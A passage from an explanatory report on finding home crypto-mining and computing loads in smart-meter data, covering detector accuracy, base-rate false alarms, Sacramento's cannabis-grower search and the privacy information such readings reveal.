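The night-only machine is easy to miss if the base load is the lowest reading of the whole day. Suppose the home's lowest daytime reading is 230 W. Adding the machine would then raise the daily minimum from 200 W to only 230 W, or half a standard deviation. Estimating the base load separately for night and day avoids this problem and also reveals when a home uses more power while everyone is asleep, which is unusual.

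For commercial buildings, Parshall uses another measure, the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A building that averages more than 50 kW and has a load factor above 0.9 would be suspicious, because few ordinary businesses use power so evenly. The load factor works poorly in homes. A home that averages 0.5 kW and peaks at 12 kW, roughly the figures for the Colorado homes, has a load factor of 0.04. Adding a 3.5 kW miner raises it only to 0.26, because cooking and other short uses still produce high peaks.

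### Loads that look similar

A lasting rise in base load can have causes other than computing. The table lists the most likely ones and the features of interval data that could help rule them out.

| Load | Usual pattern | What may separate it from computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pool pump | Runs for set hours, or slowly all day | A timer or a winter shutdown; nothing if it runs all year at one speed |
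| Well pump | Runs briefly when someone uses water | Long gaps at night and when the home is empty |
| Dehumidifier | Switches on and off with humidity | More use in damp weather; little if it runs continuously |
| Aquarium | Constant pumps, a heater that cycles and lamps on a timer | The lamps' daily schedule and the heater's cycles; nothing for the pumps |
| Medical equipment | Runs overnight or all day | Stops when the patient is away; otherwise nothing |
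| Resistance heater | Switches on and off with a thermostat | More use in cold weather; nothing if it runs at a fixed setting |
| Car charging | Several hours at more than 1 kW | Stops when the battery is full, and varies with driving |
| Grow lamps | Often 12 or 18 hours a day | A fixed daily schedule, which a miner could copy |

Car charging is among the easier loads to exclude. Shrestha and Trenbath found that Colorado homes with an electric car had about the same median power as other homes but a much wider range. The lowest readings over several nights would therefore usually exclude the car, unless it charged all night, every night.

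Medical equipment is harder to exclude, and a mistake could be more harmful. An oxygen concentrator, for example, can draw a few hundred watts around the clock. Hodgins and colleagues hoped to detect medical devices by estimating which combination of appliances best explained each half-hourly reading. Their model showed promise on simple test cases, but it was limited by uncertainty about how much power each appliance draws. They left testing on medical devices for later work. British network operators keep a register of vulnerable customers, including those who depend on medical equipment. A search could exclude these homes, but the register relies on people reporting their own circumstances.

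Several small loads can also together draw as much power as one machine. The 1,231 W home in the Sense data had an aquarium, a fan, servers, an instant hot-water system, a pool pump, a security camera and 14 consumer electronic devices. In a Bay Area home with a base load of 395 W, the largest contributor was a pump that circulated hot water. The second largest was a 90 W halogen light that the resident had left on for several years.

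Even a visit may not explain all of a home's base load. When Delforge and colleagues had an auditor measure the devices in ten homes, the devices accounted for only 70% of the base load the meters recorded.

Even if a search correctly attributed a rise in load to a computer, the owner might just have left a desktop or home server running. In the 250 English homes, 65 computers were on during the hour of lowest use, and about 5% of all the computers were drawing at least 80 W at that time.

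The size of a constant load is the most useful clue to its source. Many combinations of household equipment could explain 450 W, but a constant 3.5 kW for several weeks of mild weather has few ordinary explanations, since heaters should be off, cars should finish charging and grow lamps normally have a dark period.

### When computing replaces heating

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so heating controlled by a thermostat runs less. If the home uses electric resistance heaters, 450 W of computing replaces about 450 W of heating, and the home's total electricity use barely changes.

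A heat pump delivers more heat than the electricity it uses, because it moves heat in from outdoors. If it delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, it uses 150 W to supply 450 W of heat. The heat from a 450 W computer saves that 150 W, so the home's power rises by 300 W. An air conditioner has to remove the computer's heat, which takes an extra 150 W if it removes three units of heat per unit of electricity.

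| Home and weather | Change in heating or cooling power | Net rise |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance heating, cold weather | −450 W | About 0 W |
| Heat pump, cold weather | −150 W | 300 W |
| Gas heating, cold weather | About 0 W | About 450 W |
| No heating or cooling, mild weather | 0 W | 450 W |
| Air conditioning, hot weather | +150 W | 600 W |

Assuming a standard deviation of 60 W, the 300 W rise in the heat-pump home is still 5 standard deviations. In the home with resistance heating, the machine may not be detectable until spring.

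Suppose a home needs 150 W of heat for each degree below 16 °C. At 6 °C it needs 1,500 W. The machine provides 450 W and the heaters provide the other 1,050 W, so the total is the same as it would be without the machine. At 14 °C the home needs only 300 W, so the heaters switch off and the total is 150 W higher than it would be without the machine. Above 16 °C the machine adds its full 450 W to the total. In homes with resistance heating, a search should therefore rely on mild nights, when the machine keeps the total from falling to its old minimum.

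In this home, a 3.5 kW miner could replace 3.5 kW of heating only when the temperature outside is below about −7 °C. At 6 °C, it would produce 2,000 W more heat than the home needs, so the home's total power use would be 2,000 W higher than without the miner.

These calculations assume that the machine warms the same rooms as the heaters. A mining machine in an unheated garage would replace little heating. If the thermostat lets the home cool overnight, the heaters may be off when the search estimates the base load, and the machine's full 450 W would appear. But an owner could run the machine only when the thermostat called for heat. The total would then barely change, but the machine would have to stop in warm weather.

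How much this matters depends on the country. Palmer and colleagues cite a national figure of 8% for homes heated mainly by electricity. In Norway, where most heating is electric, Lien and colleagues assume that heating accounts for most of the electricity buildings use.

### Solar panels and batteries

In a home with solar panels or a battery, the meter measures only the exchange with the grid:

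net power = household use − solar output + battery charging − battery discharging

A negative result means the home is exporting electricity. If the panels produce 2,000 W at noon, the home with a base load of 200 W exports 1,800 W without the machine and 1,350 W with it. A passing cloud could also reduce exports by 450 W. In the Colorado homes, rooftop solar reduced the median reading by up to 0.5 kW, slightly more than the machine would add.

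Solar panels produce nothing at night, so on their own they do not affect the night-time base load. A battery can hide the machine completely. Over ten hours, the home's 200 W base load uses 2 kWh and the machine uses 4.5 kWh. A fully charged 10 kWh battery can supply both, so the meter reads zero all night with or without the machine.

The machine still uses 10.8 kWh a day, so the home must import more or export less. A meter that records both would show this in the daily balance, but a change from sunny to cloudy weather could have a larger effect. Correcting for sunshine would require measurements of the panels' output or readings from nearby homes with similar panels.

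Dull winter weather makes the machine easier to find. A battery that starts the night with only 2 kWh can supply the ordinary base load for ten hours, but lasts only about three with the machine running. The home then imports 650 W for the rest of the night. This clue disappears if the battery recharges from the grid at night, when some tariffs are cheaper, because the charging can add several kilowatts to the readings.

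Wadsworth excluded homes with solar panels or heavy overnight car charging. Doing the same in a search for computing would avoid many errors but miss any machines in those homes.

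## What happened when utilities searched for miners and cannabis growers

Only a real search shows what a detector would flag besides computers. Several utilities have run searches, mostly for loads much larger than one computer. Iranian researchers have tested detectors on customers known to have miners, and Russian developers have announced meters that detect mining. The longest and best-documented search was for cannabis growers in Sacramento.

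### Iranian customers with known miners

In *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining* (2022), Amiri and Askari tested a classifier called INBORN on data from Markazi province's electricity distribution company, where Askari works. Iranian companies had found that many ordinary customers use electricity much as miners do, so looking for unusual consumption was not enough.

INBORN first finds frequent combinations of readings that separate miners from other customers. One combination might be power between 3 and 4 kW with a power factor above 0.98 after midnight. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, then classifies each customer by how often the combinations occur. Amiri and Askari report that INBORN was more accurate than the company's existing systems.

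The meters supplied much more than ordinary interval data. *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024) lists voltage, reactive power and a separate power factor for each of the three phases among the inputs. Even so, Shakoor considers false positives the main problem, because water pumps and even electric heaters produce similar readings.

The confusion with pumps is surprising, since a conventional motor and a miner should differ in reactive power. It may occur because the meter measures the pump together with everything else on the premises, or because some pumps have electronic drives, which change the power factor.

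In *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri (2025) used 15-minute readings from 58 Markazi customers, 41 with miners and 17 without. Because labelled customers are scarce, the researchers tried to separate the two groups without using the labels, then checked the result against them. Their most accurate method starts with each customer in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only two remain.

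They also added features from dynamic mode decomposition, which looks for a fixed rule that turns each set of readings into the next:

x(t+1) ≈ A·x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of readings at time *t*, and A is a matrix fitted to the data. The eigenvalues of A describe how patterns in the readings change over time. An eigenvalue of 1 means a pattern stays constant, one between 0 and 1 means it fades, and a pair of complex eigenvalues means it repeats in a cycle. A miner's steady load should produce an eigenvalue close to 1, but a pump that runs continuously should too.

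The table compares the best accuracy in each case with a rule that needs no data at all.

| Method | Grouping without labels | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings only | 62% | 79% |
| Meter readings and the added features | 74% | 85% |
| Calling every customer a miner | 71% | 71% |

Without labels, the best result was only slightly better than calling everyone a miner. If the 74% refers to all 58 customers, the method classified 43 correctly, compared with 41 for calling everyone a miner. The researchers also tried a dozen sets of features with four grouping methods and used the labels to pick the best result, which a utility without labels could not do.

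The added features produced more correct flags but also more wrong ones. This raised accuracy in a sample where seven in ten customers had a miner. In an ordinary town, where nearly everyone is innocent, flagging more customers could easily lower accuracy. Simorgh and colleagues want both kinds of error to be rare, but they consider a method better if it misses fewer miners. For a search of a whole town, avoiding wrong flags matters more.

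Seventeen customers without miners are also too few to measure a false-positive rate. Even if a detector had correctly cleared all 17, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 16% (at the usual 95% confidence level), because

(1 − 0.16)¹⁷ ≈ 0.05

A 16% rate would wrongly flag about 160,000 of a million homes. The 58 customers may also not have been typical homes. Shakoor describes illegal miners who use the cheap electricity meant for farms and factories, including some who shut down a production line and run miners in its place. Their total use barely changes, much as it would in a home where a computer replaces an electric heater.

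### The Russian 98%

Researchers at South Ural State University in Russia have announced a smart meter that they say identifies miners with 98% accuracy. It is meant to catch miners who sign contracts as ordinary households but connect up to 200 kW of equipment, according to www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times*. About 170 average American homes together use that much power, so even a simple limit on monthly consumption would detect a load that large.

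The method forecasts how much electricity a home should use, taking into account the weather, the season, altitude, the household's social and economic position, and how people use their appliances. A home that uses far more than the forecast counts as suspicious. Saidzhon Tavarov, who described the work, said an electricity supplier provided data on residential buildings in nine cities in the Chelyabinsk region, and that meters with the method built in are operating in Tajikistan.

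The 98% figure appears to describe the accuracy of the forecasts. www1.ru does not report how many miners the method found, how many it missed or how many homes it wrongly flagged. Even if the forecasts are accurate for ordinary homes, exceeding one is a poor basis for accusing a household of mining, because a home with a heated pool or an aquarium would also use more electricity than forecast.

Other Russian projects have similar aims. www1.ru's *The world's first AI meter for combating illegal mining* (2024) describes a meter from St Petersburg State University and the companies Lartech and Energomera that automatically recognises abnormal consumption. The head of the grid company Rosseti told DL News that the company's AI system analyses data from all types of meter to find anomalies and signs of tampering. Abnormal readings are not necessarily caused by mining, so someone still has to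 investigate them.

### Miners who bypass the meter

None of these methods works if the miner's power bypasses the meter. Shakoor considers home miners who pay for their electricity easy to find, because their use jumps compared with the same period a year earlier. Many illegal miners keep that jump from being recorded by connecting to the supply ahead of the meter.

Malaysia has had many such thefts. In July 2026, police in Johor state raided four rented premises where 71 mining machines had run around the clock for about a month. Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) cites the raid as an example of the link between mining and electricity theft. If each machine drew 1,590 W, like the Antminer S9s measured in the United States, together they would have drawn 113 kW, or about 28 kW per address.

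A utility can find a load of this size by comparing two measurements. A reference meter records the power entering a street or building, and the customers' smart meters record what each of them uses. The difference should equal the energy lost as heat in the cables:

unmetered load = reference meter − sum of customers' meters − expected losses

Suppose a transformer serves 40 homes that together draw 48 kW, and the cables lose 2 kW. The reference meter should read 50 kW. If someone connects 28 kW of miners ahead of a customer's meter, the reference meter reads about 81 kW: 48 kW for the homes, 28 kW for the miners, and about 5 kW for losses, which grow with the square of the current. The customers' meters still add up to only 48 kW, so about 31 kW is unexplained after subtracting the expected 2 kW of losses.

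Shakoor says this works only if every customer has a smart meter and the meters' clocks are synchronized. In Great Britain, where a quarter of homes have no smart electricity meter, about ten of the 40 homes would typically be missing from the sum, and their ordinary use would look like theft.

If the homes' total load jumps by 30 kW at the start of a 15-minute interval and the reference meter's clock is one minute out, the reference meter counts one minute of the old load in place of the new one. That 0.5 kWh error looks like a 2 kW difference over the interval. Such errors mostly cancel over a day, so comparing daily totals is more reliable than comparing single intervals.

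Daily comparisons are also better than monthly ones for finding miners who move. The head of Rosseti described illegal mining units that are the size of a trailer or shipping container and can be quickly connected somewhere else. If a 28 kW unit stayed for one week, its average over a 30-day month would be 6.5 kW.

The comparison shows which group of customers has an unmetered load but not which address, so an inspector has to trace the cables or measure the current entering each building. Small loads are also hard to find this way. A 450 W machine connected ahead of the meter would add less than 1% to the 50 kW in the example, which is probably less than the uncertainty in the losses. If the miner pays for the electricity, the two measurements match, and the utility has to go back to looking for unusual customers.

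### How Sacramento searched for cannabis growers

Sacramento's municipal utility, SMUD, searched for cannabis growers among its paying customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that police repeatedly asked SMUD to search the records of all 650,000 customers and that SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips about homes with high electricity use. EFF represented opponents of the search in the case that led to Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026). However, much of the detail comes from a log of requests and lists, published in EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), that the city and its police chief accepted as accurate.

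To search a zip code, SMUD first listed the homes whose monthly use exceeded a threshold. Its analysts then examined hourly readings for particular patterns. A growing room should appear as a 12- or 18-hour block of high use at the same times every day.

The threshold fell repeatedly. The table gives the year each level came into use and compares the level with the average American home's draw of 1.2 kW.

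| Year | Monthly threshold | Average power over 30 days | Constant load that would take an average home to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 7,000 kWh | 9.7 kW | 8.5 kW |
| 2015 | 5,000 kWh | 6.9 kW | 5.7 kW |
| 2017 | 4,000 kWh | 5.6 kW | 4.4 kW |
| 2019 | 3,000 kWh | 4.2 kW | 3.0 kW |
| 2023 | 2,800 kWh | 3.9 kW | 2.7 kW |

The early thresholds suited large growing operations. An analyst marked one 2016 list "16+ lights". If each lamp drew 1,000 W for 12 hours a day, 16 lamps would use 5,760 kWh a month. Eight such lamps would exceed a threshold of 2,800 kWh, but so would many ordinary combinations of appliances in a large house.

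Even the lowest threshold, 2,800 kWh a month, would miss most home computers. A 450 W machine running constantly uses 324 kWh a month, which would raise the average home's total from 864 to 1,188 kWh. Six of these machines would be needed to reach the threshold. One Antminer S9 would bring the total to about 2,000 kWh, still below the threshold, while a 3.5 kW miner would bring it to about 3,400 kWh, and the home would be flagged.

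The second step would then make the miner harder to find, because a machine that runs day and night has no 12- or 18-hour pattern. SMUD did notice at least one possible case, an address with the note "bit coin?" on a list of 70 from April 2021.

The police and SMUD were sometimes careless about units. The first request in the log was for homes using "7 Kwh or more", an amount the average American home uses in about six hours. A 2015 request from the sheriff's office was for use "over 5,000 watts", a level many homes reach briefly while cooking. SMUD seems to have understood what the police meant, but an automated search using these literal thresholds would have flagged almost every home.

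### How the Sacramento search went wrong

In 2016, a police officer suggested lowering the threshold below 5,000 kWh if SMUD could do so and "still almost guarantee a grow". SMUD replied with lists of 222 addresses in four zip codes, all labelled "growing", though nobody had yet inspected the homes based on those lists. An analyst had crossed out many other addresses, so the lists did not include everyone above the threshold, but the label still made a guess based on electricity use look like a finding.

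A condition added to the formula in 2018 did little to narrow the search. An analyst described the new formula as a minimum of 4,000 kWh, plus "at least 7-kw within the previous 7 days". A home that uses 4,000 kWh a month averages 5.6 kW, so it will almost certainly exceed 7 kW at some point in a week. The second condition mostly confirmed that the heavy use had not stopped. That September, the formula produced lists of 533 addresses in 13 zip codes.

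Some entries already had an innocent explanation. A list from August 2018 has notes such as "mobile home park", where one meter may serve many homes, and "non patterned", which presumably means the hourly readings did not look like those from grow lamps.

By April 2019, a search of zip code 95824 produced only four addresses, and the analyst told the police that this was "scraping the bottom of the barrel". About two weeks later, SMUD compiled a new list of 128 addresses for the same zip code. The list was longer because the analyst now included basically anyone who had exceeded 3,000 kWh at any time in the previous year.

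Lowering the threshold at this point was especially likely to produce false alarms. If earlier searches had removed many of the large growers, a smaller share of the remaining heavy users would have been growing cannabis. The lower threshold would also have brought in many more ordinary homes. But in zip code 95823, the list shrank from 125 addresses in September to 48 the following April.

The weather probably caused false alarms too. Police asked SMUD three times in 2021 for lists of homes using more than 3,000 kWh. For zip code 95673, the lists contained 14 addresses in April, 146 in August and 31 in November. Analysts may have reviewed the April list more strictly, but air conditioning probably explains much of the difference. Only two of the 146 addresses were in the city whose police had requested the list.

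According to EFF, SMUD's analysts acknowledged that high use could come from air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house. One analyst's home had used 3,500 kWh in the previous month, enough to be flagged under the later thresholds. Some analysts also treated ethnicity as evidence, calling one home suspicious because it was "4k [kWh], Asian". This practice would have concentrated the false alarms on Asian households.

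EFF describes one of the people wrongly suspected, Alfonso Nguyen, an immigrant from Vietnam who lived with his elderly mother. Sheriff's deputies came to his home unannounced, accused him of growing cannabis and demanded to search it. When he refused, they threatened to arrest him. Nguyen had never grown cannabis. His electricity use was above average because of a spinal injury, a reason that a monthly total could not have shown.

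The 33,000 tips equal about 5% of SMUD's customers, but the same addresses probably appeared on many lists. Calculating the search's precision requires knowing how many of the reported homes contained illegal cannabis. Its recall also depends on how many growers it missed, and police had little reason to inspect homes with low electricity use.

### How many flags would be wrong

If few homes had the load, even a detector much better than Sacramento's would flag mostly homes without it. Suppose a utility searches a million homes, of which 1,000 have a mining rig and 999,000 don't.

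If 1,000 out of a million homes have a mining rig, a detector with 90% recall finds 900 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 homes that have no rig. Its precision is therefore 900 ÷ 10,890, or 8.3%, so inspectors would have to visit about 12 homes for each rig they found.

Now suppose the South Ural figure of 98% were both the recall and the specificity, which is the share of homes without a rig that the detector correctly does not flag. The detector would find 980 rigs, but with a false-positive rate of 2%, it would also flag 19,980 homes without one. Precision would fall to 4.7%, because the detector would find 80 more rigs than before but raise 9,990 more false alarms.

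The general formula is

precision = r × p ÷ [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

where *r* is recall, *p* is prevalence and *f* is the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal:

f = r × p ÷ (1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.09%

The detector must therefore wrongly flag no more than about one home in 1,110. Higher recall barely helps, since even a detector that found every rig could wrongly flag no more than one home in 1,000.

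A false-positive rate that low is hard to reach. In the Bay Area data from the previous section, 1.3% of homes had a base load of at least 1 kW. A rule that flagged all of them would have a false-positive rate about 14 times too high, unless many of those homes had mining rigs.

It would also be hard to prove that a detector's false-alarm rate was below 0.09%. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test the detector on about 3,300 homes known to have no rig and get no false alarms. The Iranian study had 17 such customers.

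With the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, precision would be 83% if one home in 20 had a rig, but only 0.9% if one in 10,000 did. A search that works in a district where home mining is common could therefore be nearly useless in a country where it is rare. Home machines running AI workloads for someone trying to avoid detection might be rarer still.

### What a second check adds

A second test can remove most of the false alarms, but only if it doesn't wrongly flag the same homes. Suppose the utility applies another test to the 10,890 flagged homes, also with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second one keeps 810 of the 900 rigs and only about 100 of the 9,990 other homes. Precision rises from 8.3% to 89%, but the utility misses 90 more rigs.

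The calculation is simpler with odds. Before any test, the odds that a home has a rig are 1 to 999. Each positive result multiplies the odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, or 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. After one positive result, the odds are 90 to 999, and after two they are 8,100 to 999, or about 8 to 1.

Two tests of the same meter data are rarely independent. A pool pump that runs all year at one speed would pass both a test for high night-time use and a test for steady use. If the second test also flagged 30% of the homes that the first had wrongly flagged, 2,997 false alarms would remain.

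| Search of a million homes, 1,000 with a rig | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 98% recall, 2% false-positive rate | 980 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 90% recall, 0.09% false-positive rate | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| First search, then an independent check | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| First search, then a check that repeats 30% of its errors | 810 | 2,997 | 21% |

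Repeating the same search a month later would not help much either, because the pump would still be running.

Evidence from outside the meter is more likely to be independent. Shakoor lists several kinds, including heat, fan noise and internet traffic. Most miners connect to a mining pool, an online service where they combine their computing power and share the earnings. Checking for this traffic could therefore distinguish a miner from a water pump, even if their electricity use looked exactly the same.

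These checks also have weaknesses. A virtual private network (VPN) can hide the connection to a mining pool, and newer machines with good ventilation are quieter. Traffic records are also enormous. One Czech study that Shakoor describes began with 3.6 billion data flows, from which the researchers selected only 16 million to analyse. Checking traffic only from the flagged homes would be much more manageable, but it would still mean examining the internet use of nearly 10,000 innocent households.

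An inspection is the most reliable check, and it should settle whether a home has a large mining rig. Deputies came to Nguyen's door to carry out this kind of check.

### Counting miners without identifying homes

A utility planning its network may only need to know roughly how many homes have miners. This is an easier problem, because wrong flags do not matter if their number is predictable. If a share *q* of all homes is flagged, the estimated prevalence is

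p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the first search, the detector flagged 10,890 of a million homes, or 1.089%. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, or 1,000 homes. This estimate is correct, even though 92% of the flagged homes are false positives.

Chance has only a small effect on this estimate. If false alarms are independent, their number would typically vary by about 100, which would change the estimate by about 110 homes. An error in the assumed false-positive rate matters much more. If the true rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag 999 more homes, and the estimate would more than double to about 2,100.

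Inspecting a random sample of the flagged homes avoids this problem. If inspectors visited 500 of the 10,890 and found rigs in 41, the utility could estimate that about 890 flagged homes had one, with a standard error of about 130. Dividing that estimate by the detector's recall would then account for the homes with rigs that it missed. The utility could inspect only the homes of volunteers, but miners would be less likely to volunteer, so the estimate would be too low.

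Regional electricity totals can sometimes reveal mining without readings from individual households. ForkLog reported that household electricity use in Russia's Irkutsk region grew fourfold in 2021 because of miners. That would mean miners used about three times as much electricity as households had used before, so the figure should be treated with some caution. But even a much smaller increase would be obvious in the regional total.

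Hajiaghapour-Moghimi and colleagues estimated that mining accounts for about 2.8% of Iran's electricity use, and calculated that if 5% of Tehran's residential customers installed mining devices, the average customer's contribution to peak demand would rise by 26.8%. A network operator would almost certainly notice an increase that large. If only one home in 1,000 mined, a fiftieth as many, the same calculation would give a rise of about 0.5%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a slightly warmer day.

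## What the same data reveals about residents, and how it can be protected

A utility that searches for miners has to analyse readings from every home, most of which have no mining rig. The same readings can show when people are at home, and more frequent readings can show much more.

### Presence

People switch things on when they are at home, so even hourly readings can help show whether anyone is there. Liang and Wang (2023), in *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data*, trained a neural network to decide, hour by hour, whether anyone was home. Its accuracy was nearly 92% on 449 days of data from five Swiss homes. However, someone was home 80% of the time, so always answering "home" would have been 80% accurate. In one home, occupied 92% of the time, that answer would have matched the network's overall accuracy.

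The result probably overstates what a utility could do with ordinary hourly data. The network also used voltage, current and the phase shift between them, which hourly data does not include, and the test days probably came from the same homes as the training days.

*Occupancy detection of residential buildings using smart meter data* (Razavi, Gharipour and colleagues, 2019) covers more than 5,000 homes over 18 months and reports that meter readings predicted present and future occupancy well. *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Building Occupancy Detection Using AMI Data* (Feng, 2020) gives an accuracy of about 90% for what appears to be the same study. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the homes were occupied.

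Whole days away are easier to spot. Eibl, Burkhart and Engel, in *Unsupervised Holiday Detection from Low-resolution Smart Metering Data*, used 15-minute readings from 869 Austrian homes over 395 days. One of their methods counts a home as empty if its highest reading between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. is no more than 100 W above its highest between 1 and 4 a.m. Boiling a kettle for three minutes during the day adds 400 W to a 15-minute average, which would be enough to show that someone was home.

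Eibl and colleagues could easily see long absences when they plotted the readings, but they had no record of when residents were actually away, so the method's accuracy is unknown. A computer that runs constantly would not hide an absence, because it raises the day and night readings equally.

### Sleep, meals and daily activities

In *Non-Intrusive Estimation of Household Behavioral Lifestyle Using Smart Meter Time-Interval Aggregation Algorithms*, Choi, Ku and Park estimated when people slept in 467 South Korean homes from 34 days of hourly readings. Their method sets bedtime at the end of the last period of high use in the evening or early hours, and waking at the start of the first such period after 5 a.m. It relies on hot and cold water meters as well as electricity, because refrigerators and routers keep drawing power while everyone is asleep. Hourly data can produce plausible sleep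 times, but the researchers did not check their estimates against when people actually slept.

Studies that recognised particular activities used much more frequent readings. *Home Activity Pattern Estimation Using Aggregated Electricity Consumption Data* (Ishizu, Mizumoto and colleagues, 2021) classified each half-hour as sleeping, cooking, going out or other activities, with 70% accuracy in eight Japanese homes over 191 days. It used a reading every 20 to 30 seconds. For a new home, the method uses the classifier from another home that seems to fit best. Its inputs include the number of peaks in power within each half-hour. A half-hourly meter records only one number for that period, so the 70% figure does not apply to ordinary interval data.

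In *Device-Free User Activity Detection using Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*, Reinhardt and Klemenjak (2020) trained disaggregation methods to recognise whole activities instead of single appliances. Breakfast, for example, could involve a bread cutter, a toaster, a stove, and a coffee maker or kettle. With a reading every 10 seconds, the best F1 scores were 0.90 for breakfast, 0.88 for cooking dinner and 0.70 for watching television. These scores come from a simulated one-person home that also supplied the training data, so activities would probably be harder to recognise in a real home outside the training data. Breakfast lasted 17 minutes on average, so a meter that records every 15 minutes would merge most of its steps into one or two readings.

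Heating and cooling are easier to detect because they use a lot of power for a long time. Wang, Henri and colleagues (2020), in *Activity Detection And Modeling Using Smart Meter Data*, detected the hours when heating or cooling was running with 98.3% accuracy, using one-minute readings from 160 homes and the outdoor temperature. Detection should still partly work with less frequent readings, but the method also used variation within each hour, which hourly readings don't show. For one household, the researchers also calculated how activities followed one another, and found that the residents prepared food straight after sleeping five times out of six.

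### What a television is showing

A screen's power use can change with the picture, so a video may leave a recognisable pattern in a home's electricity use. In *On the Non-Intrusive Extraction of Residents’ Privacy and Security Sensitive Information*, Schirmer and Mporas tested whether they could identify a video from this pattern. They divided the home's power signal into short frames and subtracted the constant part of each, which removes steady loads such as a heater that runs throughout the frame. They then compared the remaining shape with power recordings of known videos, allowing for small shifts in timing.

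Three of the four matching methods identified the video with more than 80% accuracy, and the fourth managed about 60%. The test signals and the reference recordings came from different monitors, so the match did not depend on using the same screen. But this approach can identify only videos for which it has a reference recording.

This result doesn't hold for 15- to 60-minute data, because averaging removes changes that last only a few seconds.

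### Income and health

Infrequent readings can still reveal something about the kind of people who live in a home. Schirmer and Mporas estimated residents' finances and habits from half-hourly readings of 700 London homes, using one week of data at a time. The correlation between the estimates and the labels was 0.86 for savings, 0.79 for income and 0.78 for smoking, where 1 would be perfect. It was only 0.19 for the number of children.

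However, the labels were averages for 14 groups of households, so all 50 homes from a group had the same labels. A network that recognised the group could therefore estimate its income, savings and smoking rate without learning anything specific to the home. The result suggests that half-hourly data can reveal a household's social group, but not whether a particular resident smokes.

Even daily totals may contain information about health. In *Daily Household Electricity Consumption in Community-Dwelling Older Individuals With Cognitive Impairment*, Nakagawa, Tanabe and colleagues (2025) followed 28 older people who lived alone in Japan. On days that averaged 30 °C, the ten whose test scores indicated cognitive impairment used about 7.5 kWh, compared with 11.2 kWh for the others, possibly because they used less air conditioning. This difference between two small groups is not enough to diagnose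 anyone, but it means hiding the hourly pattern does not make the data harmless.

### Objections to a search, and the replies

One objection is that the utility searches everyone to find a few. If one home in 1,000 has a computing rig, the utility analyses 999 other households to find it. A utility can reply that an overloaded transformer endangers the neighbours too, and that software can rule out most homes without anyone looking at their readings.

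The safety argument is strongest where equipment is overloaded, so the search could be limited to those areas. Suppose 10,000 of a million homes are on overloaded transformers, and these homes contain 300 of the 1,000 rigs. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would find 270 rigs and wrongly flag 97 homes, a precision of 74%, compared with 8.3% if it searched all million homes. The precision of the narrower search would be lower if those homes also had more electric heating and car charging, but the search would still leave out 99% of households.

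Another objection is that the utility collected the data for billing. Lisovich and Wicker, in *Privacy Concerns in Upcoming Residential and Commercial Demand-Response Systems*, argue that without strict regulation, detailed readings "can and will be repurposed" to reveal people's activities, preferences and even beliefs. CITRIS's *What Does Your Smart Meter Know About You?* notes that knowing when residents are home helps a utility schedule maintenance visits but could also help a burglar.

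Utilities can argue that detecting theft is part of accurate billing, and that other customers pay for stolen power and damaged equipment. This is a good reason to compare a street's supply with its customers' meters, but a weaker reason to study the habits of people who pay their bills, and it does not justify helping police look for cannabis. Detecting theft can also require inferring more personal details. *Power Profiling of Smart Grid Users Using Dynamic Time Warping* (Kim, Daghmehchi Firoozjaei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an abnormal rise in use during a vacation may indicate theft or a fault, but a utility can apply that test only if it knows when the household is on vacation.

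False alarms also disproportionately affect people with unusual needs, such as the Sacramento man whose electricity use was high because of a spinal injury. Investigators can argue that a flag is only a reason to check, and utilities can argue that an overloaded connection is dangerous whatever the cause. Those arguments justify sending an electrician, who might even help someone who depends on medical equipment, but not sending police. Exempting people with medical equipment would reduce the harm, but they would have to tell the utility about their condition.

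Finally, people may change lawful behaviour to avoid suspicion. Someone might heat their home less or give up a legal mining rig, although it is unclear how common this would be. The usual reply is that the data is too coarse to show much, and Nanjundamurthy and colleagues describe Ireland's half-hourly readings as too coarse to capture the use of domestic appliances. But coarse readings are better at hiding television viewing than at hiding whether anyone is home. Even if the data reveals little, residents may still change their behaviour if they think the utility can see more.

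### Longer intervals

Removing names from the readings is not enough to protect residents, because someone may still be able to match a pattern to a building. The *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* therefore omits readings from the year in which a building got solar panels, so that nobody could identify the building from the installation date. A utility that wants to inspect a home needs its address, so the protections below limit what the utility can learn from the readings rather than hide which home they came from.

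The simplest protection is to record less often. Eibl and colleagues note that disaggregation quickly gets worse as the intervals between readings lengthen. A daily total hides when people sleep and eat, though it may still show that they are away.

A large miner remains easy to see in daily totals. At 3.5 kW, it uses 84 kWh a day, which would nearly quadruple the average American home's 29 kWh. A 450 W machine is harder to see because it adds only 10.8 kWh. If a home's daily use has a standard deviation of 6 kWh (an assumption), that is 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 7.5 in the earlier example based on night-time readings. The utility also cannot tell from daily totals whether a load is steady, so it loses its best evidence for distinguishing a miner from a car charger or a heater.

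### Totals for groups of homes

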